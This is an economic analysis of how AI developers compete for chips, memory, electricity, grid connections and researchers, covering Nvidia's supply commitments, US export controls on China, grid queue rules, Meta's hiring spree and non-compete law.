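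Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In their model the highest bidder is certain to get the invention, while in hers spending more on research only makes an early success more likely. An invention good enough to take over the whole market is worth the same to whoever makes it, but the monopolist is in less of a hurry because it still earns money from its old product. It therefore spends less on research than the newcomer and is more likely to lose.

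Chips partly fit both models, because an order determines who gets the chips but not what they will achieve. Suppose that with enough chips a follower would have a 40% chance of building an AI model that takes the whole market, worth 150. It would pay up to 60 for the chips. A leader that now earns 100 would pay only 40 to keep them idle, since that is its expected loss if the follower gets them. The leader would match the follower's 60 only if it had the same 40% chance of success with those chips. So a follower with a promising idea could outbid a leader that only wants to keep the chips idle, provided the follower can raise the money.

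### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company may be able to profit by raising its competitors' costs more than its own, even if they stay in business. This can be profitable immediately, whereas selling below cost to drive out a rival means losing money now in the hope of earning it back.

Suppose two developers each spend $10 a month to serve a customer, half of it on compute. The leader has long-term contracts that fix the price of 90% of its compute, while the follower buys everything at current prices. If extra orders from the leader push current prices up by 20%, the follower's monthly cost per customer rises by $1.00 and the leader's by $0.10. If the follower then raises its monthly price by $0.50 and the leader matches it, the leader earns $0.40 more per customer than before. Without the contracts, the leader's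 cost would also rise by $1.00, and it would earn $0.50 less than before.

### How fast supply can grow

How much a purchase hurts other buyers depends on how quickly suppliers can make more. Suppose they sell *S* units and buyers other than the leader take *D* of them. For each 1% rise in price, suppliers increase output by σ percent and the other buyers cut their purchases by η percent. If the leader orders more, the share of its extra order that comes out of the other buyers' supply is approximately

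*D*η / (*D*η + *S*σ).

The table applies this to an extra order of 10 units in a market of 100, where other buyers had been taking 40 and η is 1. The numbers are illustrative.

| Response of supply, σ | Rise in price | Units that other buyers lose, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3% | 1.2 |

An advanced chip factory takes years to build, so for the first year or two the market is close to the top row. Later it moves down the table, partly because large orders help suppliers pay for new factories. A leader would have to place larger and larger orders to keep its followers short of chips, and each order would give suppliers more reason to expand.

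The effect on the race may also be modest. Under Gan's rule, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so a follower with a quarter less compute would do research 13% more slowly. In the six-month example, that slowdown widens the resting gap from 6 points to 6.2, or to about 7.2 if the shortage also slows copying by 13%.

### Where the supply chain is tight

Many companies help make an AI chip. A designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to a manufacturer, which for the best chips is almost always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A packaging company mounts the processor and memory on a base called a substrate. Other companies test the result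 and build it into servers.

The scarcest input limits how many AI chips can be made. A chip designer with plenty of wafers but no memory has no finished chips to sell, so a company could hold back its rivals by buying up a single scarce component.

Memory seems to have been the component in shortest supply in 2026. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, executives said memory prices were extreme, had risen more than they expected and would rise further in the coming year. They blamed much of the scarcity on the AI boom. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028, but the company expected enough supplies for growth of only about 70%, leaving about 15% of demand unmet in dollar terms. Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year.

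Nvidia is also reserving capacity at other stages of the supply chain. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. Nvidia helps pay for their expansion in return for a claim on the output, which will arrive in 2027 and 2028.

Buyers often reserve memory long before manufacturers make it. Micron said in December 2025 that it had already agreed on prices and volumes for all the high-bandwidth memory it would produce in 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI had announced letters of intent, not orders, under which Samsung and SK Hynix would aim to produce 900,000 memory wafers a month for its data centers. Press reports put that at up to 40% of world output, which indicates how much of the market one developer might want.

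### What buyers committed in 2026

By August 2026, large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory (Shilov, 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*). Google led with $811 billion, while Apple had committed only $57 billion. In a securities filing on November 2, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

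Nvidia has to buy most of what goes into its products. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* lists $279 billion in commitments for supply and capacity, $29 billion for cloud services, and up to $105 billion in credit support for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. Most of the $279 billion is for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026) in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that by November the supply commitments had apparently reached $390 billion, and the total owed or promised to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion.

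The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a slightly earlier total. "Guarantees" is a misleading word because, judging by the August figures, more than half of the $530 billion is purchase commitments. When Nvidia guarantees a customer's payments, it pays only if the customer does not. When it commits to buying memory, it has to take the memory or settle with the supplier, and other buyers cannot have that memory in the meantime.

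Adding these totals together would be misleading. When Anthropic rents servers from a cloud company, the cloud company orders chips from Nvidia and Nvidia orders memory from SK Hynix, so the same memory can appear in three companies' commitments. The totals also cover different numbers of years, and some of the money is for buildings and electricity. Disclosed quantities are more informative than these totals. Amazon's cloud business, for example, will install 2 million more Nvidia processors between August 2026 and July 2028.

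### Who gains from Nvidia's buying

Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's purchases effectively deny rival chip designers enough production capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. Some of those rivals are also AI leaders. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and OpenAI and Anthropic are developing chips too. If Nvidia takes up the memory and packaging these chips need, the leading AI developers will depend on Nvidia for longer.

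Nvidia has little reason to help one AI developer shut out the rest. A single dominant customer could demand lower prices or switch to its own chips. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in several frontier developers, and it lists models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's Gemini, and China's DeepSeek and Qwen among those that run on its hardware. It also promises some smaller cloud companies a minimum income from their data centers, so that banks will lend to them, and takes a share of what they earn above that minimum.

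Liang (2026) reports in *Nvidia underwrites its own demand, and that may be harder to copy* that the investor Gavin Baker thinks competitors may find this kind of financing harder to copy than Nvidia's chips. If Baker is right, the financing protects Nvidia's lead in chips while spreading compute among more AI developers.

Nvidia favors some customers. Its credit supports OpenAI's campus and nearly two gigawatts of compute for another frontier developer, which gives those companies a better chance of getting chips than their own finances would. Small companies do worse in a shortage. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that had always rented computing capacity and now find it harder to get. This can happen without anyone planning it, because shortages tend to hit buyers without long-term contracts first.

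Google could try to deny compute to its rivals more directly by keeping all its TPUs for Gemini. But Anthropic writes that Google and Amazon are increasing production of their own chips to meet demand from American frontier developers and their customers. Gilbert and Newbery's argument suggests that Google sells because its rivals could otherwise turn to Nvidia or Amazon, so it would lose revenue by refusing without keeping anyone out. Google would have more reason to refuse if every other supplier had sold out.

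### What American export controls cover

A government can deny chips to a rival country without buying any. The supplier loses sales, but a shortage makes that loss smaller, because Nvidia can find other buyers for chips it can't send to China. Those buyers may well be American developers, in which case the policy helps the leader as well as hindering the follower.

The United States began its present export controls on October 7, 2022, with limits on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 the bureau added more chipmaking equipment and some high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). China was trying to make its own AI chips by then, and a shortage of either the equipment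 or the memory could hold it back.

In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. Officials had refused these exports by default, but under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) they decide case by case. The exporter must certify that its sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American users. China may receive at most half as many of each chip as American users do.

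These conditions put American buyers first in line for scarce capacity. Sales to China have been tiny so far. H200 shipments there brought in under $900 million in the quarter that ended in July 2026, less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Nvidia also left China out of its forecasts for data center chips. The figure doesn't show whether American licensing or Chinese reluctance to depend on American chips did more to keep sales low.

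Other rules apply to Chinese companies abroad. Under guidance from May, companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips wherever the chips go (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department announced stricter controls on chips for overseas data centers whose computing power Chinese companies might use. It also required new licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect three days later.

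### How much the controls have slowed China

The controls probably explain only part of China's shortage of compute. *Why America Wins*, an older forecast by the AI Futures Project, tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cited reports that these companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025.

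A quarter of the money buys about 16% as much compute at 1.6 times the price, compared with 25% at the normal price. On these figures, the controls account for a factor of 1.6 in the 6.4-fold gap, and lower spending accounts for the other factor of four. By Gan's rule, 1.6 times as much compute would speed up Chinese research by about 26%. This estimate may understate the effect of the controls, since Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

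Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese developers name compute as a main constraint and blame export controls for the shortage. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic has an interest in such quotations, but the complaints are more believable because evidence that the controls work makes Washington less likely to lift them.

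Chinese models were still only months behind in late 2026, four years after the controls began. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Stockpiles also helped. AI Futures Project says DeepSeek bought many chips just before the controls took effect. A stockpile becomes less useful as better chips appear, so the controls may hurt Chinese developers more after several years than at first.

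A country can also make up for a shortage by concentrating its chips. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips and the United States had 75%, divided among many companies. It expected China to put two thirds of its share into one national project from 2026, giving that project 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. Dozens of Chinese companies are still developing competitive models, so concentration on that scale does not seem to have happened.

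### Smuggled and rented chips

Higher prices in China also make smuggling more profitable. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. A case involving a company called Megaspeed may be larger. Johnson cites reports that it made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Both cases rest on accusations, and neither sum measures how much computing power Chinese developers gained.

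Spending on enforcement has been small by comparison. AI Futures Project put the bureau's whole annual budget at about $200 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

Renting was easier than smuggling, because the law covered selling chips but not using them over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The November rule tries to limit such access without a new law, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). For the rule to work, data centers will have to find out who really owns and controls their customers, which smugglers use shell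 companies to hide.

### The push for Chinese chips

Denying chips to a rival gives it a reason to make its own. Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and they can improve their products with practice. Meituan trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, which suggests that the chips are already usable. Anthropic doubts that export controls have made much difference to China's chipmaking effort, and points out that China was investing heavily in chips for years before 2022.

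Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that time. If Nvidia's output tripled, for example, Huawei's would grow by half.

China's main difficulty is manufacturing. Without ASML's most advanced machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces fewer working chips per wafer, and the chips perform worse. AI Futures Project adds that a recent Huawei system needed about twice the wafer and memory area to match Nvidia's equivalent, even with wafers from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. China also cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, so more processors alone would not solve the problem.

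AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if the United States also cut off equipment and components. The group was confident in an American lead because it expected the decisive period to come in 2027 and 2028. If that period came in the 2030s instead, the group thought China would be in a strong position.

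## Electricity, grid connections and sites

A developer with enough chips still needs a site with enough power to run them. An advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, chips included, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American price in JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), running one kilowatt all year costs about $1,600. If the data center lasts five years, doubling the electricity price would raise its total yearly cost by only about 15%. Developers can therefore outbid most other users of electricity, but new power lines and power plants still take years to build.

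### From an empty site to a running data center

The developer first needs land, ideally near a high-voltage line with spare capacity, and permission from local authorities to build. It then asks the utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers study whether the grid can safely carry the extra demand and which upgrades it would need. Utilities and grid operators receive far more requests than they can handle quickly, so the developer waits in a queue.

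Meanwhile the developer orders transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level that equipment can use. If the region has too little generating capacity, someone also has to build a power plant, which waits in a separate queue. Developers often help get a plant built by agreeing to buy its electricity for many years. Once the power arrives, they install their servers in stages.

The table gives typical waits. The figure for power plants comes from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), and the others come from the IEA.

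| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Connecting a data center to the grid | 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Connecting and building an American power plant | 4.8 years after joining the queue |
| Getting a gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Getting a transformer | 2 to 3 years |

These steps overlap, so the slowest one determines the opening date. Average times for land and permits are harder to estimate because towns and counties make their own rules.

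The choice of site can matter more than anything the developer does afterwards. According to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, power projects that reached construction in 2025 had taken an average of 2.9 years in Texas and more than seven in California and New York. Waits have also grown, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025). A typical American power plant took 22 months from connection request to operation in 2008, and 55 months in 2024.

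Some long-term contracts will not deliver power for years. By the end of 2025, data center operators had agreements linked to 45 gigawatts (GW) of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier. The IEA does not expect the first of these reactors until around 2030.

### Holding a place in line

A developer that ordered gas turbines early has an advantage, because a later rival may be unable to buy them from the manufacturer at all. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens had nearly 70 GW on order and quoted waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). A single AI developer could hardly corner this market, since it competes with utilities all over the world and can easily end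 up behind them in the queue.

A place in a grid queue usually belongs to a particular site, so a latecomer has to buy the project or join the back of the queue. Regulators also tend to protect existing arrangements when they change the rules. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between American states, told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users. One of them was PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago and expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers causing 30 GW of that. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC told PJM that the reforms should apply to the future and not disrupt existing deals.

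PJM planned to cut power during emergencies to large users that had not brought matching new generation. Power Magazine reported that the plan would initially cover only users entering service after June 1, 2027, which would have left older data centers with a more reliable supply than their newer competitors. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

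Data center operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. They may expect to use the rest later, but until then nobody else can count on that capacity. As with idle chips, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an operator is planning for growth or keeping the capacity from rivals.

### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose two developers have the same compute today and both plan to double it every six months. One stays on schedule, but the other gets no new power for two years and can add compute only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The IEA estimates that the computing per watt of leading chips has risen 30% to 40% a year, and the table uses 35%. It also uses Gan's rule that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research.

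| Months | Compute on schedule | Compute without new power | Delayed developer's share of its rival's compute | Its research pace relative to its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.2 | 58% | 76% |
| 12 | 4 | 1.4 | 34% | 58% |
| 18 | 8 | 1.6 | 20% | 44% |
| 24 | 16 | 1.8 | 11% | 34% |

Over the two years, the delayed developer loses about three quarters of its planned computation. In the earlier race example, if the follower's own research fell to 34% of its normal pace and stayed there, the resting gap would widen only from 6 points to about 7, because the follower still learns from the leader. The catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 20.

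This is close to a worst case, because most developers have several sites and a delay at one doesn't stop the others. If half the planned growth went ahead, the developer would end with at least 53% of its rival's compute and do research at 73% of its rival's pace.

The assumed growth is also very fast. Even with better chips, 16 times the compute takes almost nine times the power. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of AI data centers worldwide more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of a little over fourfold in two years. A leader may therefore run short of power too. If its compute doubled only once a year, the delayed developer would still have 46% as much compute as the leader after two years.

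### Ways around the queue

A developer can generate its own electricity, usually from natural gas. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building.

On-site power is not clearly faster than a grid connection unless the developer already has turbines on order. An on-site plant needs spare capacity because it has no grid to fall back on when a turbine fails, and because the power use of AI servers can swing widely within a second. The IEA calculates that the plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center's demand, so a 1 GW data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generation. Developers must also wait in line for turbines, and the line got longer when orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy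 nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

Renting from a cloud company with spare capacity is quicker than building, because the tenant doesn't have to queue for a grid connection. However, the cloud company may also be a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic. Many older buildings are unsuitable because AI servers drew 11 times as much power for their size in 2025 as in 2020, and replacing a building's cooling system is costly.

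Developers can also build abroad. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Middle East had almost 10 GW of data centers planned, but most of the largest projects were at a very early stage. War is also a risk there, and the IEA notes that data centers in conflict zones have already come under attack.

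Some developers could get power sooner by agreeing to use less when the grid is strained. The electrical engineer Savalia (2026) argues in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* that flexible customers will get connected faster. This may suit a follower better than a leader, because a company can pause an experiment for a few hours more easily than it can pause a service with hundreds of millions of users.

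Scarce power therefore favors companies that already have connected sites, which are not necessarily those with the best AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used about a quarter of all data center electricity in 2024, but of the four only Google shares the lead in AI. A shortage of sites could help Amazon or Meta catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely heavily on other companies' data centers. A startup with neither sites nor rich partners would struggle.

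### Speculative requests and new rules

Many requests in the queues will never become data centers. In Texas, the queue of large users grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, although the state's record demand is 85 GW. Power plant queues have the same problem. Only 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association.

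Grid operators have started to remove weak projects from their connection queues. Wilson (2026) found that seven American operators removed 460 GW between 2023 and 2026. Reforms in many countries require larger upfront payments, set tighter deadlines, or let projects that are ready move ahead of others. In the United States, FERC wants large users to guarantee a minimum contribution to the cost of the grid, as the law firm White & Case explains.

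Such rules limit hoarding by making it more expensive for developers to hold places they don't need. But a deposit may drive out small AI companies along with speculators, and it would hardly affect a buyer prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on one site.

Shorter reviews would help newcomers more. In November 2026 PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). PJM also has a temporary fast track for power plants, but it takes at most ten requests a year (Troutman Energy Report, *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track*, 2026). A faster study does not shorten the wait for a transformer. At the end of November, Allsup reported that the rules facing developers were more fragmented than ever (*Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast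 lane they hoped for*, 2026). Large companies can cope more easily because they can afford specialists in each region.

### Local opposition and moratoria

Neighbors can stop a project that has money, chips and a grid connection. In a Gallup survey published in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Opponents' concerns include electricity bills and the environment. The IEA cites a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

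A moratorium, or temporary ban, on new data centers affects every developer that wants to build but usually leaves existing sites running. Singapore paused new projects in 2019 and has since invited applications for 200 megawatts, a fifth of what one very large AI campus might use. Companies already there kept their sites and faced fewer new competitors.

The protection would not last long for an AI leader that needs much more power every year. Its existing sites would soon be too small, and it would have to look for new ones like everyone else. Local bans would mostly move construction to other states. A national moratorium would hold back all American developers, which would help followers in other countries.

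### China's advantage in power

China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, compared with 4,670 TWh in the United States. JPMorganChase reports that China's annual output has grown by more than 2,500 TWh since 2019, while America's has grown by 221 TWh. China may add 3.4 terawatts of generating capacity by 2030, almost six times as much as the United States.

These totals exaggerate the difference for AI. All the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, which is less than 5% of China's generation and about 10% of America's. The United States has enough electricity in total, but often can't deliver another gigawatt to a particular place quickly. China's advantage is that it builds so much every year that it is more likely to have capacity ready.

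Chinese electricity is also cheaper, at an average of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Compared with the American average, that saves about $900 per kilowatt each year, which is less than a tenth of the yearly cost per kilowatt of an advanced data center. Developers around Dallas pay about the same as the Chinese average. Low prices matter more if a country has to use inefficient chips. At average prices, a Chinese developer whose chips needed twice as much electricity for the same work would still pay slightly less for power than an American one.

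China's surplus of electricity does little for now to close its gap with the United States, because China lacks chips. Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against building too many data centers, and developers have canceled many projects, which suggests that China isn't short of power or sites. If China obtained many more chips, through its own factories or looser export controls, it could probably put them to work sooner than American developers could.

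China might also use its position as a supplier of power equipment against the leader. The IEA warns that some technologies that power AI servers depend on materials from a few producers, notably China, and that trade restrictions have already targeted battery parts and minerals for power electronics. JPMorganChase thinks this dependence has made Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes. American chip controls could therefore lead China to restrict materials that American data centers need.

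## Hiring away and holding on to researchers

A developer with chips and power still needs people who can use them to build a better model, and few people have trained a frontier model. A developer that hires one of them from a rival gains a skilled worker and whatever that person knows about the rival's methods. The rival loses the worker but keeps the knowledge, because other staff still have it.

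In the six-month example, suppose that leader and follower have equally large research teams, that a tenth of the follower's team moves to the leader, and that having 10% more or fewer researchers changes the pace of research by 5%. The leader's speed *v* rises from 1 point a month to 1.05, and the follower's own research *a* falls from 0.2 to 0.19. The resting gap grows from 6 points to about 6.5. Five sixths of that increase comes from the leader's faster research and only one sixth from the follower's slower research, so hiring people just to keep them from a rival would achieve little.

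Knowledge matters more when the follower hires from the leader. One well-informed hire would narrow the gap only temporarily, but a steady stream of departures would keep it narrower by raising δ. If departures accounted for a quarter of all diffusion, preventing all of them would widen the resting gap from 6 points to 8.

### Meta's hiring spree

Meta began the most expensive attempt to return to the frontier by hiring in 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) recounts that Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, mainly to get its founder, Alexandr Wang, and his best people. Meta spent over $1 billion more to buy out the venture fund of two other recruits. By the end of June it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) named four who signed on a single Friday.

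*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Wired report that Meta offered researchers pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years. A Meta spokesman called the report false. The reported maximum would be $75 million a year, about 0.1% of the $66 billion to $72 billion that Meta then expected to spend in 2025. A researcher who made the company's computing even slightly more productive could be worth that much, so pay rises with spending on compute.

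At least eight people left the new team within about two months, some for OpenAI, according to Gizmodo. Andrew Tulloch, one of Meta's best-paid recruits, left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he had waited until the company launched its new family of models.

Results also took time. The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and did worse on most benchmarks than two Chinese open-weight models from the same period. By July, Kan and colleagues thought an updated version was about as good as GLM-5.2. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claimed the best performance on personal and professional tasks that a model carries out as an agent. So Meta took about 16 months to reach the front in one area, by its own account.

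It is hard to tell how much of this the recruits achieved, because Meta was also adding compute very quickly and had assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks. OpenAI, which lost the most people to Meta in the first weeks, still shares the lead.

Losing researchers hurt small companies more. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, lost Tulloch to Meta and had lost several more of its founders and staff by January 2026. Fortune (2026) explains that even after raising huge sums, such startups can't afford many pay packages as big as those large companies offer.

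### Taking the staff and leaving the company

A large company can also hire a startup's leaders and pay to license its technology without buying the startup. The investors get their money back, and the buyer usually avoids a merger review. The table gives three well-known cases, with the payments reported in the press.

| Startup and buyer | Date | Payment | Who moved | What happened to the startup |
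|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI, Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of the three founders and most of about 70 staff | Gave up its consumer chatbot business to serve companies |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Kept its chatbots but stopped building its own large models |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest within days |

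These deals can remove a follower from the race, which hiring a few of its people would not do. Inflection had been training models to compete with OpenAI's, but its frontier research ended when the team left. In the Windsurf case, Google also got people OpenAI had wanted. OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion, but that deal collapsed.

But researchers hired through such deals can still leave. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI and a co-author of the 2017 paper behind modern language models, became a co-leader of Google's Gemini after the deal. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later, as 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) recounts. The Windsurf team also did not put Google ahead. A year after that deal, Kan and colleagues still thought Google was far from having a compelling product for AI coding agents.

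### Non-competes and notice periods

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872, with narrow exceptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. In Britain, non-competes are enforceable if reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's London staff had non-competes of six months to a year, during which the company paid them not to work. Chinese law allows up to two years for senior and technical staff, if the employer pays compensation.

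A fairly short delay may be enough to protect a leader's methods. If a researcher leaves when the leader is six months ahead and waits six months before joining the follower, a follower that has kept pace will have reached the level the leader was at when the researcher left. After a year, it will be well past that level. An ordinary notice period of a few weeks protects almost nothing. Even after a longer delay, the researcher still brings skill, judgment and a memory of experiments that failed, so the delay protects particular methods better than it protects the lead as a whole.

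### What California's rule did to the spread of knowledge

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs spread what they knew. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested part of this argument and found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside the state. Rates were similarly high in the computer industry elsewhere in California, but not in the state's other industries, so the law was probably not the only cause.

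Michigan offers a cleaner test because its legislature made non-competes enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, while repealing other laws. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patents to follow inventors from job to job. After the change, Michigan inventors moved between employers about 8% less often, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialties, which many AI researchers have. A later study by Marx, Singh and Fleming found that enforcement also drove inventors, especially the most productive ones, to states without it.

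Knowledge seems to spread when people change jobs. Almeida and Kogut (1999) studied citations between semiconductor patents and found that engineers who moved between companies spread knowledge within a region, most clearly in Silicon Valley. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found that when American states made non-competes easier to enforce, patenting fell by 16% to 19% over the following decade. Rules that help a leader keep its staff might therefore slow its own progress too.

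The rule shortens any one American company's lead, because its staff can easily move to a competitor, but it probably helps American developers as a group stay ahead of foreign ones.

### China's travel restrictions

A government can stop researchers from leaving the country. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). By May 2026, people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). Similar limits had long applied to officials and to managers of state companies.

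Meta bought Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. In April 2026, China told Meta to undo the purchase and kept Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, as Nusca (2026) reports in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*.

New rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten China's industrial or technological security (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026)). Later that month, the Taiwanese site Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, reported that some researchers' and executives' spouses and children now needed approval too. The restrictions were not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families they covered.

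Here a follower is protecting itself from a leader that pays more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American companies pay about twice as much even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

The restrictions may keep skilled people in China, but they also hurt Chinese developers. Researchers who can't travel learn less from colleagues abroad, and a Chinese scientist in California may hesitate to go home if leaving again requires permission. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects "the tacit layer", the know-how that people pass on in person and seldom write down, to stop moving. Nusca cites Damien Ma of Carnegie China, who thinks rewards keep talent better than restrictions do.

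### Where researchers went in 2026

The best recent figures come from the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in spring 2023, but only two by summer 2026. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

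The table combines Zeki's figures with older ones on retention from the investment firm SignalFire, which Fortune reported in June 2025.

| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Share of the previous two years' hires still there (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 67% |
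| Google DeepMind | About 2 in mid-2026 | 27% | 78% |

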